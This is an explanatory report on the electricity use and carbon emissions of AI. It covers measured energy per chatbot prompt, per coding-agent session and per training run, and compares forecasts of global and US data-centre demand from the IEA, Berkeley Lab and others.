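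Data centre demand is much more geographically concentrated than electric vehicle demand, a difference that world totals don't show. Razzouk attributes about half of all US electricity demand growth in 2025 to data centres, and McKibben notes that they use a quarter of Virginia's power. Electric vehicles use about 1.5% of the electricity in China and in Europe, where they are most common, and they draw it through millions of separate chargers. A utility can strengthen its network street by street as people buy cars, but a single large data centre can need a new power line and a new source of supply within a couple of years.

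In his 2024 column *Is AI Too Power-Hungry for Our Own Good?*, Michael Webber, an energy engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, expected AI to need tens of gigawatts in the United States and thought this modest next to the coming demand from electric vehicles and heat pumps. But AI developers want the power immediately, so they compete with everyone else waiting for a grid connection. In a 2025 essay reproduced by Writing Partners, Samaras, Strubell and Krishnan attribute 22% of new electricity demand to AI and data centres, but still call it the most urgent part because it is growing so fast in so few places. Scientific American's *AI Needs to Be More Energy-Efficient* says that sudden, huge demand from any industry makes it harder to stop using fossil fuels.

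Most electric cars are parked overnight, so their owners can charge them when power is cheap or clean. Data centres run day and night, though operators can delay some computing. Unlike car owners, some data centre operators also generate power with their own gas turbines, which are often small and inefficient. A cleaner grid does not reduce the emissions from those turbines.

Opponents' best reply to the analogy is that data centres compete with other users for electricity. Yau argues for serving other uses first, and the displacement formula can quantify that argument. If the supply of electricity is fixed and a data centre takes a kilowatt-hour that would have charged a vehicle, the power plants emit what they would have emitted anyway, but someone burns the oil that the vehicle would have displaced, which adds about 1,195 grams. This is more than the 435 grams that average accounting assigns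 to the data centre, and it would be the same on a clean grid. Drivers seldom lose their charging to a data centre, so a more realistic case is a bus depot or an electric steelworks waiting for a connection. The argument loses its force wherever supply can expand to serve both uses.

### Air conditioning and steel

Air conditioning is a closer match for AI than electric vehicles are. It makes life better but doesn't replace a dirtier machine, so, like AI, it brings no automatic emissions savings, and its emissions depend on the grid. It also uses a lot of electricity. *Reality Check / Environment*, an advocacy page from Progressives for AI, compares the 254 TWh that US homes used for air conditioning in 2020 with the 176 TWh that US data centres used in 2023. The years differ, and data centres have grown since, but the comparison is right to within an order of magnitude. Governments respond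 to air conditioning's energy use with efficiency standards and cleaner power, and hardly anyone proposes a ban.

People tolerate the emissions from air conditioning partly because cooling keeps people alive in a heatwave. Someone who thinks AI is mostly useless or harmful won't agree that its emissions deserve the same tolerance, and carbon figures can't settle that disagreement. Air conditioners are also spread across millions of buildings, while a few companies decide where to put the largest data centres and how to power them.

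Steelmaking is a closer comparison in that respect, because a steelworks is a large industrial site whose owner chooses its energy supply. Most steelmakers still burn coal on the premises, and a cleaner grid does little to cut emissions from a blast furnace or from a data centre with its own gas plant. An electric furnace that replaces a blast furnace can be credited with the emissions it avoids, as an electric car can. Climate policy generally aims to make steel production cleaner, and the European Union charges for the industry's emissions through a carbon market instead of banning new mills. A similar approach to AI would regulate the power supply and let companies build data centres if they can meet the rules.

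The comparison with electric cars shows that running on a grid that burns fossil fuels isn't enough to make AI objectionable, but it doesn't show that AI's emissions are acceptable. An electric car that replaces a petrol car lowers emissions on almost any of today's grids, even if the grid never improves. A data centre that replaces nothing adds emissions until its power is clean, so the case for building it depends on how soon that happens and whether its benefits are worth the emissions until then.

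## Measured energy of AI tasks and training runs

Independent estimates agree fairly well that a short chatbot answer uses about a third of a watt-hour of electricity. A job given to a coding agent, a program that calls an AI model repeatedly until the work is done, uses perhaps 400 times as much, but that estimate comes from one person's usage logs. The largest known training run used about 310 gigawatt-hours (GWh), or 0.31 TWh, according to an outside estimate.

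### Metering a live service

The 0.24 Wh Gemini figure quoted earlier comes from Google's own measurements. Elsworth and colleagues listed every model that helps to serve the app, including those that classify and route prompts, and identified the machines each one runs on. They added up the electricity those machines used over a day or longer, including idle time, multiplied it by the site's PUE and divided by the number of prompts. They left out training, users' devices and the network outside Google's data centres.

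To get Google's figure of 0.24 Wh for a median text prompt, Elsworth and colleagues ranked the models by average energy per prompt and reported the average for the model that served the prompt halfway along the ranking. They preferred this to a plain average because a small share of prompts uses a disproportionate amount of energy, either because they are long or because they go to models that few people use. The figure fairly describes a typical text prompt, but multiplying it by the number of prompts would understate Google's total energy use for prompts.

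The paper also gives a lower figure of 0.10 Wh, which a company could honestly publish instead. It counts only the AI chips that are actively working, and only in the most efficient tenth of Google's data centres, to mimic a laboratory benchmark. Across all the data centres, those chips used 0.14 Wh. Choosing the best sites therefore accounts for 0.04 Wh of the gap between the paper's two figures, and leaving out ordinary processors, idle machines and the building accounts for the other 0.10 Wh.

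Sam Altman wrote in a June 2025 blog post that the average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 Wh, without explaining how the figure was calculated. It is close to Google's figure, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it covers the same equipment.

### Metering open models and modelling busy servers

Researchers without access to a company's meters can measure the energy use of an open model by running it on their own hardware. The result depends heavily on how many requests they process at once.

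A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time. For each token, the chip fetches the model's parameters from memory, which uses far more energy than the calculations do. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) uses figures of 11.68 picojoules for each bit fetched and 0.52 picojoules for each calculation. At those rates, fetching all the parameters of a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 13 joules, while the calculations for one token take about 0.2. Commercial services rely on batching, which means handling many requests together so that the chip fetches the parameters once for all of them. In a batch of 100, each request's share of the fetching energy falls to 0.13 joules per token.

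Benchmarks that don't batch requests give much higher energy figures than those that do. AI Energy Score, a benchmark from Hugging Face and Salesforce, processes one request at a time. It gives about 1 Wh per query for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, after an adjustment for numerical precision. ML.ENERGY, an academic benchmark that simulates a busy service, gives 0.04 Wh for the same model.

Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, who compiled those two figures, took a different approach and calculated what a busy server should use:

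**energy per query = server power × PUE × tokens in the answer ÷ tokens generated per second**

A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips draws about 7.1 kilowatts under load. If it generates 2,300 tokens a second across all users (a number chosen here to match the study's result) and the PUE is 1.2, each token takes 3.7 joules, and a 300-token answer takes about 1,100 joules, or 0.31 Wh.

The study repeated this calculation 10,000 times with different answer lengths, power levels and PUEs, for three open models with more than 200 billion parameters. The median was 0.31 Wh, and half the results fell between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. When the median answer grew to 5,000 tokens, typical of models that reason at length before replying, the median energy rose to 3.91 Wh. In the 2026 version in the journal *Joule*, Oviedo and colleagues attribute part of the increase to long answers reducing the number of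 requests a server can handle at once.

The same study shows why the median query is a poor guide to total energy use. A billion ordinary queries take 0.73 GWh, or 0.73 Wh each, more than twice the median. Long answers raise the average, and the total includes an extra 31% for networking, spare machines and uneven demand. If a tenth of the queries need long reasoning, the total rises to 1.7 GWh.

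All eight authors work for Microsoft, which benefits from low figures. They conclude that estimates based on unrealistic conditions, including a well-known 2023 estimate of about 3 Wh per ChatGPT query, are 4 to 20 times too high. Outside measurements mostly support them. All but one of the measurements they found that imitate a commercial service fell within the middle half of their own results, and the exception was lower. But most of those measurements count only the GPUs, so they should be lower than a figure for the whole site.

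The energy use of closed models such as Claude and GPT is harder to measure, because outsiders can't meter them or even learn their size. Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* matches each closed model to open models that perform similarly, using more than 2,400 test runs on known hardware. This method may not detect that a closed model is unusually efficient or wasteful.

### TokWatt's comparison of tasks

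*TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collected 134 published estimates from 13 sources and recorded whether each one counted the AI chips, the rest of the server, idle machines, the building or the making of the hardware. Bahi then adjusted the estimates so that they all covered the server and the building, multiplying those that covered only the chips by 1.72, a factor taken from Google's breakdown, and those that left out only the building by 1.13. Most estimates needed no change.

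For each task, Bahi chose the most relevant estimates and took their median. For a short chat answer, these covered the default models of large chatbot services or similar deployments. The range runs from the lowest to the highest value that any of the chosen estimates allows.

| Task | Energy (Wh) | Range (Wh) | Estimates used | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 | 7 | 5 |
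| One image | 1.2 | 0.63–13 | 3 | 2 |
| Chat about a long document | 2.9 | 2.5–6.0 | 3 | 2 |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 | 1.1–34 | 10 | 2 |
| One short video | 124 | 4.3–944 | 3 | 2 |
| One agent task | 150 | 60–290 | 1 | 1 |
| One coding-agent session | 321 | 41–1,200 | 2 | 2 |
| One developer's day with coding agents | 2,150 | 1,200–5,900 | 2 | 2 |

The figure for a short chat answer is the most reliable. All 33 estimates, including those Bahi excluded, differ by up to a factor of 100, but much of that variation comes from differences in model size. The five estimates for ChatGPT's or Gemini's default model, or for a similar generic service, range from 0.24 to 0.42 Wh.

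The other figures rest on much less evidence. Nine of the ten estimates for a reasoning answer come from a single modelling study, although Oviedo and colleagues' estimate of 3.91 Wh is close to the resulting figure. The video figure is the middle of three estimates, which range from 4.3 Wh for an open model on one chip to 944 Wh for a newer version of another open model. No company has published measurements for its closed video models or its agents.

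TokWatt's common boundary leaves out training, idle machines and hardware manufacture, so its figures are somewhat low. The conversion also can't correct for how busy the machines were. Multiplying Google's 0.10 Wh by the factor of 1.72 gives 0.17 Wh, well short of the 0.24 Wh that Google measured.

### Energy used by agents

The 150 Wh figure for an agent task comes from Zeke Hausfather, a climate scientist at the payments company Stripe. In *The real energy use of agentic AI*, published by The Climate Brink in August 2026, he analysed eight weeks of his own work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The program logs every call to the model and the number of tokens processed, so he didn't have to guess his usage.

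He had typed 1,138 prompts, which set off more than 14,000 calls to the model, about 12 per prompt, and processed 3.2 billion tokens. His prompts averaged 2.9 million tokens each, compared with around a thousand for an ordinary chat exchange. He estimates that they used about 170 kWh (range 70 to 330), or 150 Wh per prompt. At the published rates for chatbots, the same number of prompts would have used about 0.3 kWh.

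About 96% of the tokens were context that the agent reread, and only 0.4% were text and code that the model wrote. Each time an agent opens a file or runs a command, the model rereads the instructions, the files and the results so far. The service stores the results of its earlier processing, so rereading takes much less energy than reading something new, but Anthropic hasn't published how much less. Hausfather assumed that rereading a token takes 10% of the energy of reading a new one, because Anthropic charges 10% as much for it. He also tested 1% and 25% as lower and upper limits.

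That assumption matters more than anything else in the calculation. Simon Couch, who studied his own use of coding agents in January 2026, estimated energy per million tokens at 1,950 Wh for writing, 390 Wh for reading new text and 39 Wh for rereading. With Hausfather's token counts, those rates give:

| Tokens | Number (millions) | Energy (kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the model | 13 | 25 |
| New text read | 115 | 45 |
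| Text reread from the cache | 3,072 | 120 |
| **Total** | **3,200** | **190** |

The total falls to about 82 kWh if rereading takes only 1% of the energy of reading new text, and rises to about 370 kWh if it takes 25%. An agent's energy use is therefore uncertain by a factor of about four even when the log is exact.

Hausfather also ran his token counts through three published sets of conversion factors and got estimates of roughly 70 to 330 kWh. These provide limited support because none of the three sets is based on measurements of Claude, and one infers energy from the prices Anthropic charges. He also had to correct his token count after Claude, which helped with the analysis, doubled the total by counting duplicate log files.

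Hausfather's median session used about 600 Wh, against 41 Wh for Couch's. The gap comes almost entirely from how much work they gave the agent. Hausfather's sessions processed about ten million tokens and Couch's about 592,000, so both used 60 to 70 Wh per million tokens. Hausfather's heaviest day, when several agents worked on a large geospatial analysis at once, used 11 kWh. He thinks people like him use agents far more than most users do, though he expects others to follow as agents spread.

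The 150 Wh figure is an average per typed prompt, and a prompt can be a one-word reply or the start of an hour's work, so TokWatt is too precise in listing it as the energy of "one task". The order of magnitude is better supported. Pal (2026), in *AI’s energy tax was already concerning*, reports a study from KAIST, a South Korean university, that also found agents using over a hundred times the energy of conventional AI.

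Some press reports mistakenly give the energy use of AI agents in kilowatt-hours instead of watt-hours, which overstates it by a factor of 1,000. A prompt that took 150 kWh would use as much electricity as an average American home does in five days.

### From watt-hours to grams of CO2

The calculator that comes with TokWatt starts from an example day of AI use: twenty short answers (7 Wh), three reasoning answers (14 Wh), one chat about a long document (3 Wh), two images (2 Wh) and one agent task (150 Wh). That adds up to 176 Wh, or 0.176 kWh. On a grid that emits 400 grams per kWh, a little cleaner than the world average, the day's emissions are:

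**0.176 kWh × 400 g/kWh = 70 g of CO2**

The electric car in the earlier example would go about 900 metres on the same electricity. Without the agent task, the day's tasks use 26 Wh and emit about 10 grams. Bahi's range for the whole day is 70 to 444 Wh, or 28 to 178 grams.

The power supply changes the result at least as much. The day's use emits 3 grams of CO2 at France's 19.6 grams per kWh. Sustainable AI Group assumes by default that a data centre runs on its own gas plant at 640 grams per kWh, which would raise the day's emissions to 113 grams. Hausfather's use, at the US average of 341 grams per kWh, emits about 370 kg of CO2 a year, or 2% of an average American's emissions.

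These figures leave out the energy used to develop the models. Ostrovsky includes a share of it and estimates 0.6 Wh per message to a free chatbot, roughly twice the usual figure.

### Efficiency gains and the move to agents

Google's median AI prompt used 33 times less energy in May 2025 than a year earlier. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to keeping machines busier, for a combined factor of about 32. The model improvements include activating only a small part of a model for each prompt and training smaller models to imitate larger ones.

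Google's reported 33-fold gain in one year implies that its median prompt used about 8 Wh in May 2024, more than the 3 Wh that Oviedo and colleagues consider an overestimate for ChatGPT in 2023. Part of the gain may come from using the median. If Google moved most of its traffic from a large model to a small one, the median prompt would be one handled by the small model, and the reported figure would drop steeply even if the large model became no more efficient. Users still got their answers for much less energy, but a gain of this size in one year is a poor basis for extrapolation.

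Further efficiency gains are likely. Oviedo and colleagues think that improvements already in use or close to it could cut energy per query by another 8 to 20 times. Their cautious estimate multiplies a factor of 1.5 from hardware, 2 from better management of requests and 2.5 from the models themselves. According to figures Hausfather quotes, Nvidia's chips have become about 150 times more efficient since 2016. He estimates that his eight weeks of work would have used 950 kWh on hardware from 2020.

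Agents can quickly undo efficiency gains of this size. If a user whose chat prompts use 0.24 Wh each replaces one in twenty with a 150 Wh agent task, the average rises to 7.7 Wh, close to Google's median before the 33-fold improvement. The agent does far more work than a chat answer, so energy per unit of useful work may still be falling. But emissions depend on total energy, and cheaper computing encourages people to give agents larger jobs. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts growth in capacity for running agents at 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity.

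### Training runs

The energy of a training run is easier to define than that of a prompt:

**training energy = number of chips × power per chip × hours × PUE**

The power per chip has to include a share of the server's other equipment. Lakim, Almazrouei and colleagues (2022) included this share in *A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor*, which covers a family of Arabic language models. The largest, with 13 billion parameters, needed 33,000 chip-hours. Each chip drew 400 watts, plus 70 watts for its share of the ordinary processors, in a data centre with a PUE of 1.5. That comes to about 23 megawatt-hours (MWh), roughly what two American homes use in a year.

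Public worry about training goes back to a 2019 paper by Emma Strubell, Ananya Ganesh and Andrew McCallum. Their largest figure was 284 tonnes of CO2, about as much as five cars emit over their lifetimes, and many readers took it for the emissions from training one language model. Lakim and colleagues point out that the figure was for neural architecture search, in which a program trains a huge number of candidate designs to find a good one. Developers of very large models rarely do this. Google had run the search, and Google researchers led by David Patterson later estimated its actual emissions at 3.2 tonnes. Strubell's paper also estimated that an ordinary training run emits about as much as a trans-American flight, a figure Schön and colleagues cite.

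Patterson's group also estimated that training GPT-3, the 2020 model that preceded ChatGPT, used 1,287 MWh and emitted 552 tonnes of CO2 equivalent. BLOOM, which is almost the same size, was trained in France two years later. Sasha Luccioni and two co-authors put its training energy at 433 MWh and its emissions at about 25 tonnes.

| Model | Energy | Emissions from electricity | Carbon intensity |
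|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 1,287 MWh | 552 tonnes | 429 g/kWh |
| BLOOM (2022) | 433 MWh | 25 tonnes | 57 g/kWh |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 310,000 MWh | 150,000 tonnes | 490 g/kWh |

Training BLOOM used a third as much energy as training GPT-3 and caused less than a twentieth of the emissions. Most of the difference in emissions comes from the French grid, which supports the case for fixing the power supply. xAI's Grok 4 supports the other side. Its training used about 240 times as much energy as GPT-3's, so it would have emitted some 18,000 tonnes even on BLOOM's grid.

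The Grok 4 figures are estimates by Epoch AI. They start from 246 million chip-hours on H100s, which draw up to 700 watts each. Epoch AI multiplied the resulting energy by 2.03 to include other equipment, by 0.75 because chips run below their maximum on average, and by a PUE of 1.2, which gives about 310 GWh. These factors imply that the chips use about 41% of the site's power, in line with the 40% that Epoch AI's *AI energy use* gives for AI data centres generally. The chip-hours figure is the least reliable input because it rests on vague public statements by xAI.

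Epoch AI estimated emissions by assuming that gas turbines at xAI's Memphis site supplied all the power. It compared the energy used with the total energy 4,000 Americans use in a year, including petrol, heating and industry. The same 310 GWh would supply about 29,000 homes with electricity for a year.

The French AI company Mistral disclosed more than most developers in July 2025, when it published a life-cycle study of its model Large 2 with the consultancy Carbone 4 and the French environment agency. Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes the study as finding that training plus 18 months of use emitted 20,400 tonnes of CO2-equivalent, and that a 400-token answer emits 1.14 grams. The total equals the emissions of about 18 billion such answers, but it can't be compared with the training figures in the table because it includes use. The 1.14 grams is nearly 40 times what Google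 reports for a Gemini prompt, and outsiders can't find out why because Mistral didn't publish the energy per answer.

Frontier models have improved a great deal since Grok 4, but in mid-2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4's training run as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 calculations. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that developers have put much of their computing into experiments to find better training methods. Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model, but it did not seem much better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5. A company may have completed a larger run without disclosing its size.

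The power drawn by a single training run has still grown about twentyfold since GPT-3, according to Poleg's *Frontier training power draw*. The largest runs now draw more than 100 megawatts. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by Epoch AI and EPRI, a US electricity research institute, forecasts that the largest run in 2030 will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. The forecast assumes that computing per run keeps growing four- to fivefold a year, while chips improve by about 40% a year and runs get only slightly longer. Epoch AI acknowledges that suppliers may not be able to provide that much power in time. A year later, no run larger than Grok 4 is known, which is another reason to doubt the forecast.

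### How energy divides between training and use

In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that AI's power demand was split about equally between training, experiments and inference. Newer evidence on individual companies suggests that final training runs take a smaller share. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI divided its 2025 computing roughly evenly between research and inference, with more going to research the year before. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) put final runs at 9.6% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. The shares for two smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3% and 22.6%.

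If OpenAI's 2024 share still applied in 2025, final training runs accounted for about 5% of its total spending on computing. Their share of energy was probably somewhat higher, because an experiment that leaves chips idle uses less electricity per dollar than a final run that keeps them busy. In the much smaller Noor project, the main runs used about 70% of the electricity.

OpenAI's numbers also allow a rough check on the energy of a chat answer. Its computing capacity grew from 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, and would have used around 10 TWh over the year at full power. Half of that, 5 TWh, would have gone to inference. ChatGPT was answering about 2.5 billion queries a day in mid-2025. At Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh per query, a year at that rate would take 0.31 TWh, or about 6% of the energy for inference. If the machines drew only half their rated power, the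 share would be 12%.

Altman's figure may be too low, or it may cover less of the equipment than it seems to. But much of the gap probably comes from machines kept idle in reserve and from other work, such as long reasoning, images, video, coding agents and business customers' use of OpenAI's models in their own products. AI companies have published no energy figures for most of this work.

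## Data-centre electricity statistics and forecasts

Estimates of AI's total electricity use start from data centres as a whole. The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, published in April 2026, puts data-centre consumption at 485 TWh in 2025. Consumption grew by 17% that year across all data centres and by 50% at AI-focused sites, which have large numbers of specialised AI chips. The IEA's central forecast for 2030 is about 950 TWh, nearly half of it at AI-focused sites. That total would be 3% of world electricity demand.

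Going from 485 to 950 TWh in five years requires growth of about 14% a year, since (950 ÷ 485)^(1/5) = 1.144. This is a little slower than the growth in 2025.

Other electricity use is growing too. World demand was 28,600 TWh in 2025, and Industrial Info Resources' *IEA: Global Electric Power Demand to Rise in 2026 and 2027* reports that the agency forecasts growth of 3.6% in 2026 and 3.8% in 2027. At 3.6% a year, the world would use about 5,500 TWh more in 2030 than in 2025. The extra 465 TWh for data centres would be 8% of that increase. The IEA, which counts from 2024, puts the share at just under 10%. Countries therefore have to find clean supply for more than 90% of the new demand even if nobody builds another data centre.

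### How analysts build the totals

Nobody collects meter readings from all the world's data centres. The IEA instead counts servers, using a method that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre, developed over two decades. Market research firms estimate how many servers manufacturers ship each year. Analysts add up several years of shipments, leave out the machines that owners have probably retired, and estimate the average power of each remaining type:

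**average power = idle power + utilisation × (maximum power − idle power)**

Forecasts of data-centre electricity use depend on assumptions about servers' idle power and utilisation, which outsiders have little data to check. For example, a server that draws 2 kilowatts when idle and 10 at most would average 3.6 kilowatts at 20% utilisation. If it idled at 3 kilowatts and ran at 30% utilisation, it would average 5.1 kilowatts, or 42% more. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) tested a change of this size for servers that run inference in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, the Berkeley laboratory's latest national estimate. It raised their 2030 forecast by 21%, whereas assuming 15% fewer AI chips lowered the forecast by only 11%.

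The IEA then adds the energy used by storage and network equipment, and multiplies the sum by the PUE to include the energy the building uses beyond its computing equipment. For 2025 it estimates 352 TWh of computing energy and an average PUE of 1.38, which makes 485 TWh. It uses project databases and market revenues to help divide the total among countries.

Installed capacity is a poor substitute for this kind of count. The IEA puts it at 114 gigawatts, which would use about 1,000 TWh a year at full power, twice the estimated consumption. Lists of planned projects are even less reliable. In Texas, where the record peak demand is 85 gigawatts, requests to connect large loads rose from 63 gigawatts in December 2024 to over 230 in January 2026. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) reports that when Ohio Power required financial commitments from large customers, requests fell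 from more than 30 gigawatts to 13.

A forecast also needs an estimate of future chip shipments, but orders extend only six months to two years ahead. Smith and colleagues describe how much estimates beyond that change. The market research firm IDC, for example, has cut its forecast of AI chips shipped in 2030 by as much as half. Over a similar period it raised its revenue forecast, because manufacturers are moving to fewer, more powerful chips.

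The IEA models four cases to account for the uncertainty. Data centres use 833 TWh in 2030 if adoption is slow and returns disappoint, and 1,008 TWh if adoption is rapid. The range is narrow for such a young industry because, according to the IEA, suppliers can't deliver much faster whatever the demand: memory makers can support about 25 gigawatts of new AI servers a year through 2027, transformers take two to three years to arrive, and gas turbines take about five. By 2035 the range widens to between 942 and 1,637 TWh.

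### Why the forecasts differ

| Estimate (TWh) | 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, IEA central case | 485 | 945 | 1,193 |
| World, Gartner | 447 | over 1,200 | |
| World, BloombergNEF | | | 2,354 |
| United States, IEA central case | 224 | 426 | |
| United States, Smith and colleagues | | 649 (521–843) | |

Gartner's starting estimate is lower than the IEA's, but it expects data-centre electricity use to grow by about 22% a year, reaching 565 TWh in 2026 and 702 TWh in 2027. Nearly all of the growth comes from AI. Gartner forecasts that AI servers' use will rise from 95 TWh in 2025 to 258 TWh in 2027, and conventional servers' from 193 to 200 TWh. Cooling and other infrastructure account for the rest of the total. In November 2025, Gartner (2025) expected data centres to use 980 TWh in 2030. Seven months later, its forecast for that year was at least 220 TWh higher.

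BloombergNEF forecasts that data centres will use 7% of the world's electricity in 2035, about twice as much as in the IEA's central case. Much of that gap comes from the years after 2030, when growth in the IEA's central case slows from 14% a year to under 5%. If growth stayed at 14%, data centres would use about 1,850 TWh in 2035, which would close more than half the gap. BloombergNEF also describes its figure as a fourfold increase, which implies a starting point near 590 TWh, so BloombergNEF either counts more than the IEA does or measures from a later year. The IEA calls its 2035 numbers exploratory.

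Analysts disagree even about how much electricity US data centres have already used. The IEA's figure for 2025 is 224 TWh. The International Data Center Authority, a think tank, puts it at 256 TWh, according to E&E News' *Data centers’ global power consumption jumps 17%*. The Energy Institute, which publishes an annual statistical review of world energy, puts it at nearly 313 TWh, McCarthy reports for Canary Media. That is nearly 40% of the institute's world total, which implies a total of around 800 TWh.

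Differences in scope can produce gaps of this size. For example, Smith and colleagues leave out cryptocurrency mining. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (2025), the energy-efficiency advocate Amory Lovins quotes a government estimate that mining used 0.6% to 2.3% of US electricity in 2024. Including mining would add roughly 25 to 95 TWh.

The forecasts for 2030 are further apart. Smith and colleagues expect US data centres to use 649 TWh, or 11.8% of the country's electricity, up from 192 TWh and 4.7% in 2024. Even the bottom of their range is well above the IEA's forecast of 426 TWh, although the two teams use similar methods. Smith and colleagues attribute the gap to assumptions about chip shipments. They have no data on where companies install custom AI chips such as Google's, so they assign all of them to the United States. Unlike the IEA, they also don't account for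 shortages of equipment or grid power. Replacing the IEA's US figure with theirs would raise the world total in 2030 to about 1,170 TWh, above the IEA's highest case.

The forecast of 649 TWh may be too high. The US Energy Information Administration expects the country's total electricity use to grow by 2.2% in 2026 and 1.6% in 2027, according to Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026). That comes to about 160 TWh over the two years. If data centres grew steadily towards Smith and colleagues' forecast, they alone would add about 130 TWh, leaving very little for growth in factories, heating and electric cars. At least one of the two forecasts is probably wrong. EPRI's range for 2030, about 390 to 800 TWh, includes both the IEA's figure and Smith and colleagues'.

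Kolasi and Damiani, in *The Global Energy and Emissions Footprint of AI Diffusion*, reach a much higher figure by including energy used outside data centres. They estimate that AI accounts for as much as 1.1% of all the energy the world uses in 2026, including fuel for transport and heating, which is more than the United Kingdom uses. All data centres' electricity use in 2025 was only about 0.4% of the world's final energy consumption, based on the IEA's figures, so most of the 1.1% must come from elsewhere. Kolasi and Damiani count the energy used to make chips, steel and concrete, and they define AI broadly enough to include self-driving cars and industrial robots. They acknowledge flaws and omissions and call the result a first-order approximation. It is a reasonable attempt to measure a whole industry's footprint, but it isn't comparable with the IEA's total, which covers only the electricity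 data centres use.

### Small world share, large local share

Data centres use slightly more than 1.5% of the world's electricity, but 20% to 30% of the electricity in the states and city regions where they cluster. The IEA finds that countries with 60% of the world's people have 9% of its data-centre capacity. About 65% of the capacity now under construction is in existing clusters.

Data centres already use a quarter of Virginia's electricity. Lovins reports contracts for another 40 gigawatts in the north of the state, about eight times the existing data-centre load there. If nothing limits that growth, Virginia's total electricity use could nearly triple by 2040.

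Ireland has the clearest national statistics. Data centres there used 7.66 TWh in 2025, up 10% in a year, according to the Irish Examiner's *Data centres accounted for 23% of all Ireland's electricity usage last year*. Their share was 5% in 2015. Homes used 28% in 2025, and the country's total consumption had risen by 34% over the decade, says Ireland's statistics office, the CSO. Those numbers imply that data centres caused about three-quarters of the whole increase. (The CSO has to identify them partly by searching customer records for the names of known operators, so the count may not be exact.)

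The share of growth can be much larger than the share of use:

**share of new demand = share of existing demand × data-centre growth rate ÷ total growth rate**

Data centres accounted for 1.5% × 17 ÷ 3, or about 8%, of the growth in the world's electricity demand in 2025. In the United States, they started from 4.5% of demand and grew by 22%, on the IEA's figures. Total demand there grew by 2%, according to the news report *Data Centers Drove Half Of All Growth In US Electricity Use*, so data centres accounted for 4.5% × 22 ÷ 2, or about half, of the growth. The American share is six times the world's, partly because data centres are a bigger part of the economy there and partly because other electricity demand is growing slowly. Even 2% growth was more than three times the country's average over the previous decade, and utilities used to flat demand now have to build quickly.

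### The record of past forecasts

McKibben recalled the coal industry's 1999 claim that information technology would use half of US electricity by 2020. Lovins writes that officials believed it and companies built hundreds of power plants that nobody needed. Smith and colleagues collected estimates that US data centres used 60 to 80 TWh in about 2017, or around 2% of national demand. The coal industry's claim also covered computers in homes and offices, but they can't account for the gap between 2% and half.

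Eric Masanet and colleagues estimated in *Science* in 2020 that data centres worldwide used only 6% more electricity in 2018 than in 2010, although they did about six and a half times as much computing. Chips had improved, software let many jobs share one server, and firms had moved work from their own server rooms to huge data centres with far less overhead.

The industry can't repeat all of those savings. Cooling and other overheads used about 133 TWh in 2025, the difference between the IEA's figures for whole sites and for their computing equipment. Eliminating all of that use would offset less than two years of growth at the 2025 rate.

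Other forecasts were too low. Berkeley Lab predicted in its 2016 report that US data-centre electricity demand would stay flat, according to *LBNL Data Center Energy Reports*, an annotated comparison of the lab's studies. In its 2024 report, the lab found that demand had tripled in a decade.

In May 2025, Lovins warned that forecasters were repeating the mistake of 1999. US grid electricity use had fallen in 2023 and risen by an unremarkable 2% in 2024, and data centres' share had risen only from 4.4% to 4.5%. He estimated that AI used only about a tenth of data centres' power and thought its effect on demand was barely distinguishable from normal variation. He argued that building power plants and grids to meet the forecasts could waste hundreds of billions of dollars.

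Part of this was out of date within a year. Lovins thought data centres could plausibly account for a quarter of US demand growth over the rest of the decade, but in 2025 they accounted for half. By Gartner's figures, AI servers used 21% of data-centre electricity that year, excluding cooling. Forecasters have mostly raised their estimates since Lovins wrote. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) gives a range for US data-centre demand in 2030 that is 60% higher than in its earlier scenarios, though the IEA has barely changed its world forecast.

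Lovins was right about other things. US electricity demand is still growing by only about 2% a year, and data centres' share of world growth is within the 5% to 10% he cited. His main warning concerns plants that utilities are ordering now, so it can't be tested for several years. The project pipelines in Texas and Ohio suggest that many of the requests behind those orders won't lead to data centres. Such an overestimate harms the climate if utilities respond with gas plants, because the plants can keep selling power to other customers when the data centres don't appear.

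### The rebound effect

The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. If the tenfold gain applied to everything they did, they did 15 times as much work as in 2024.

Some of that growth may be a rebound effect, the extra use that follows when efficiency makes a service cheaper. If the energy per task halves and people run a third more tasks, total use still falls by a third. If they run twice as many, total use stays the same, and if they run more than that, it rises. Economists call such a rise the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in the 19th century that Britain burned more coal as its steam engines became more efficient.

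Kolasi and Damiani call data centres a canonical example of the Jevons paradox. Marshall (2026), in *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*, quotes the Berkeley researchers as finding that growth in computing demand has "more than offset" gains in hardware efficiency. That is good evidence that total electricity use rises despite efficiency gains, but it doesn't show how much of the rise happened because AI got cheaper. AI also got much better over the same period. The largest providers tripled their active users and increased their revenue fivefold in a year, according to the IEA, and people would probably have paid for more capable models even if prices had stayed the same. The paradox also doesn't always hold. From 2010 to 2018, computing became far more efficient and people used much more of it, but total energy use barely changed.

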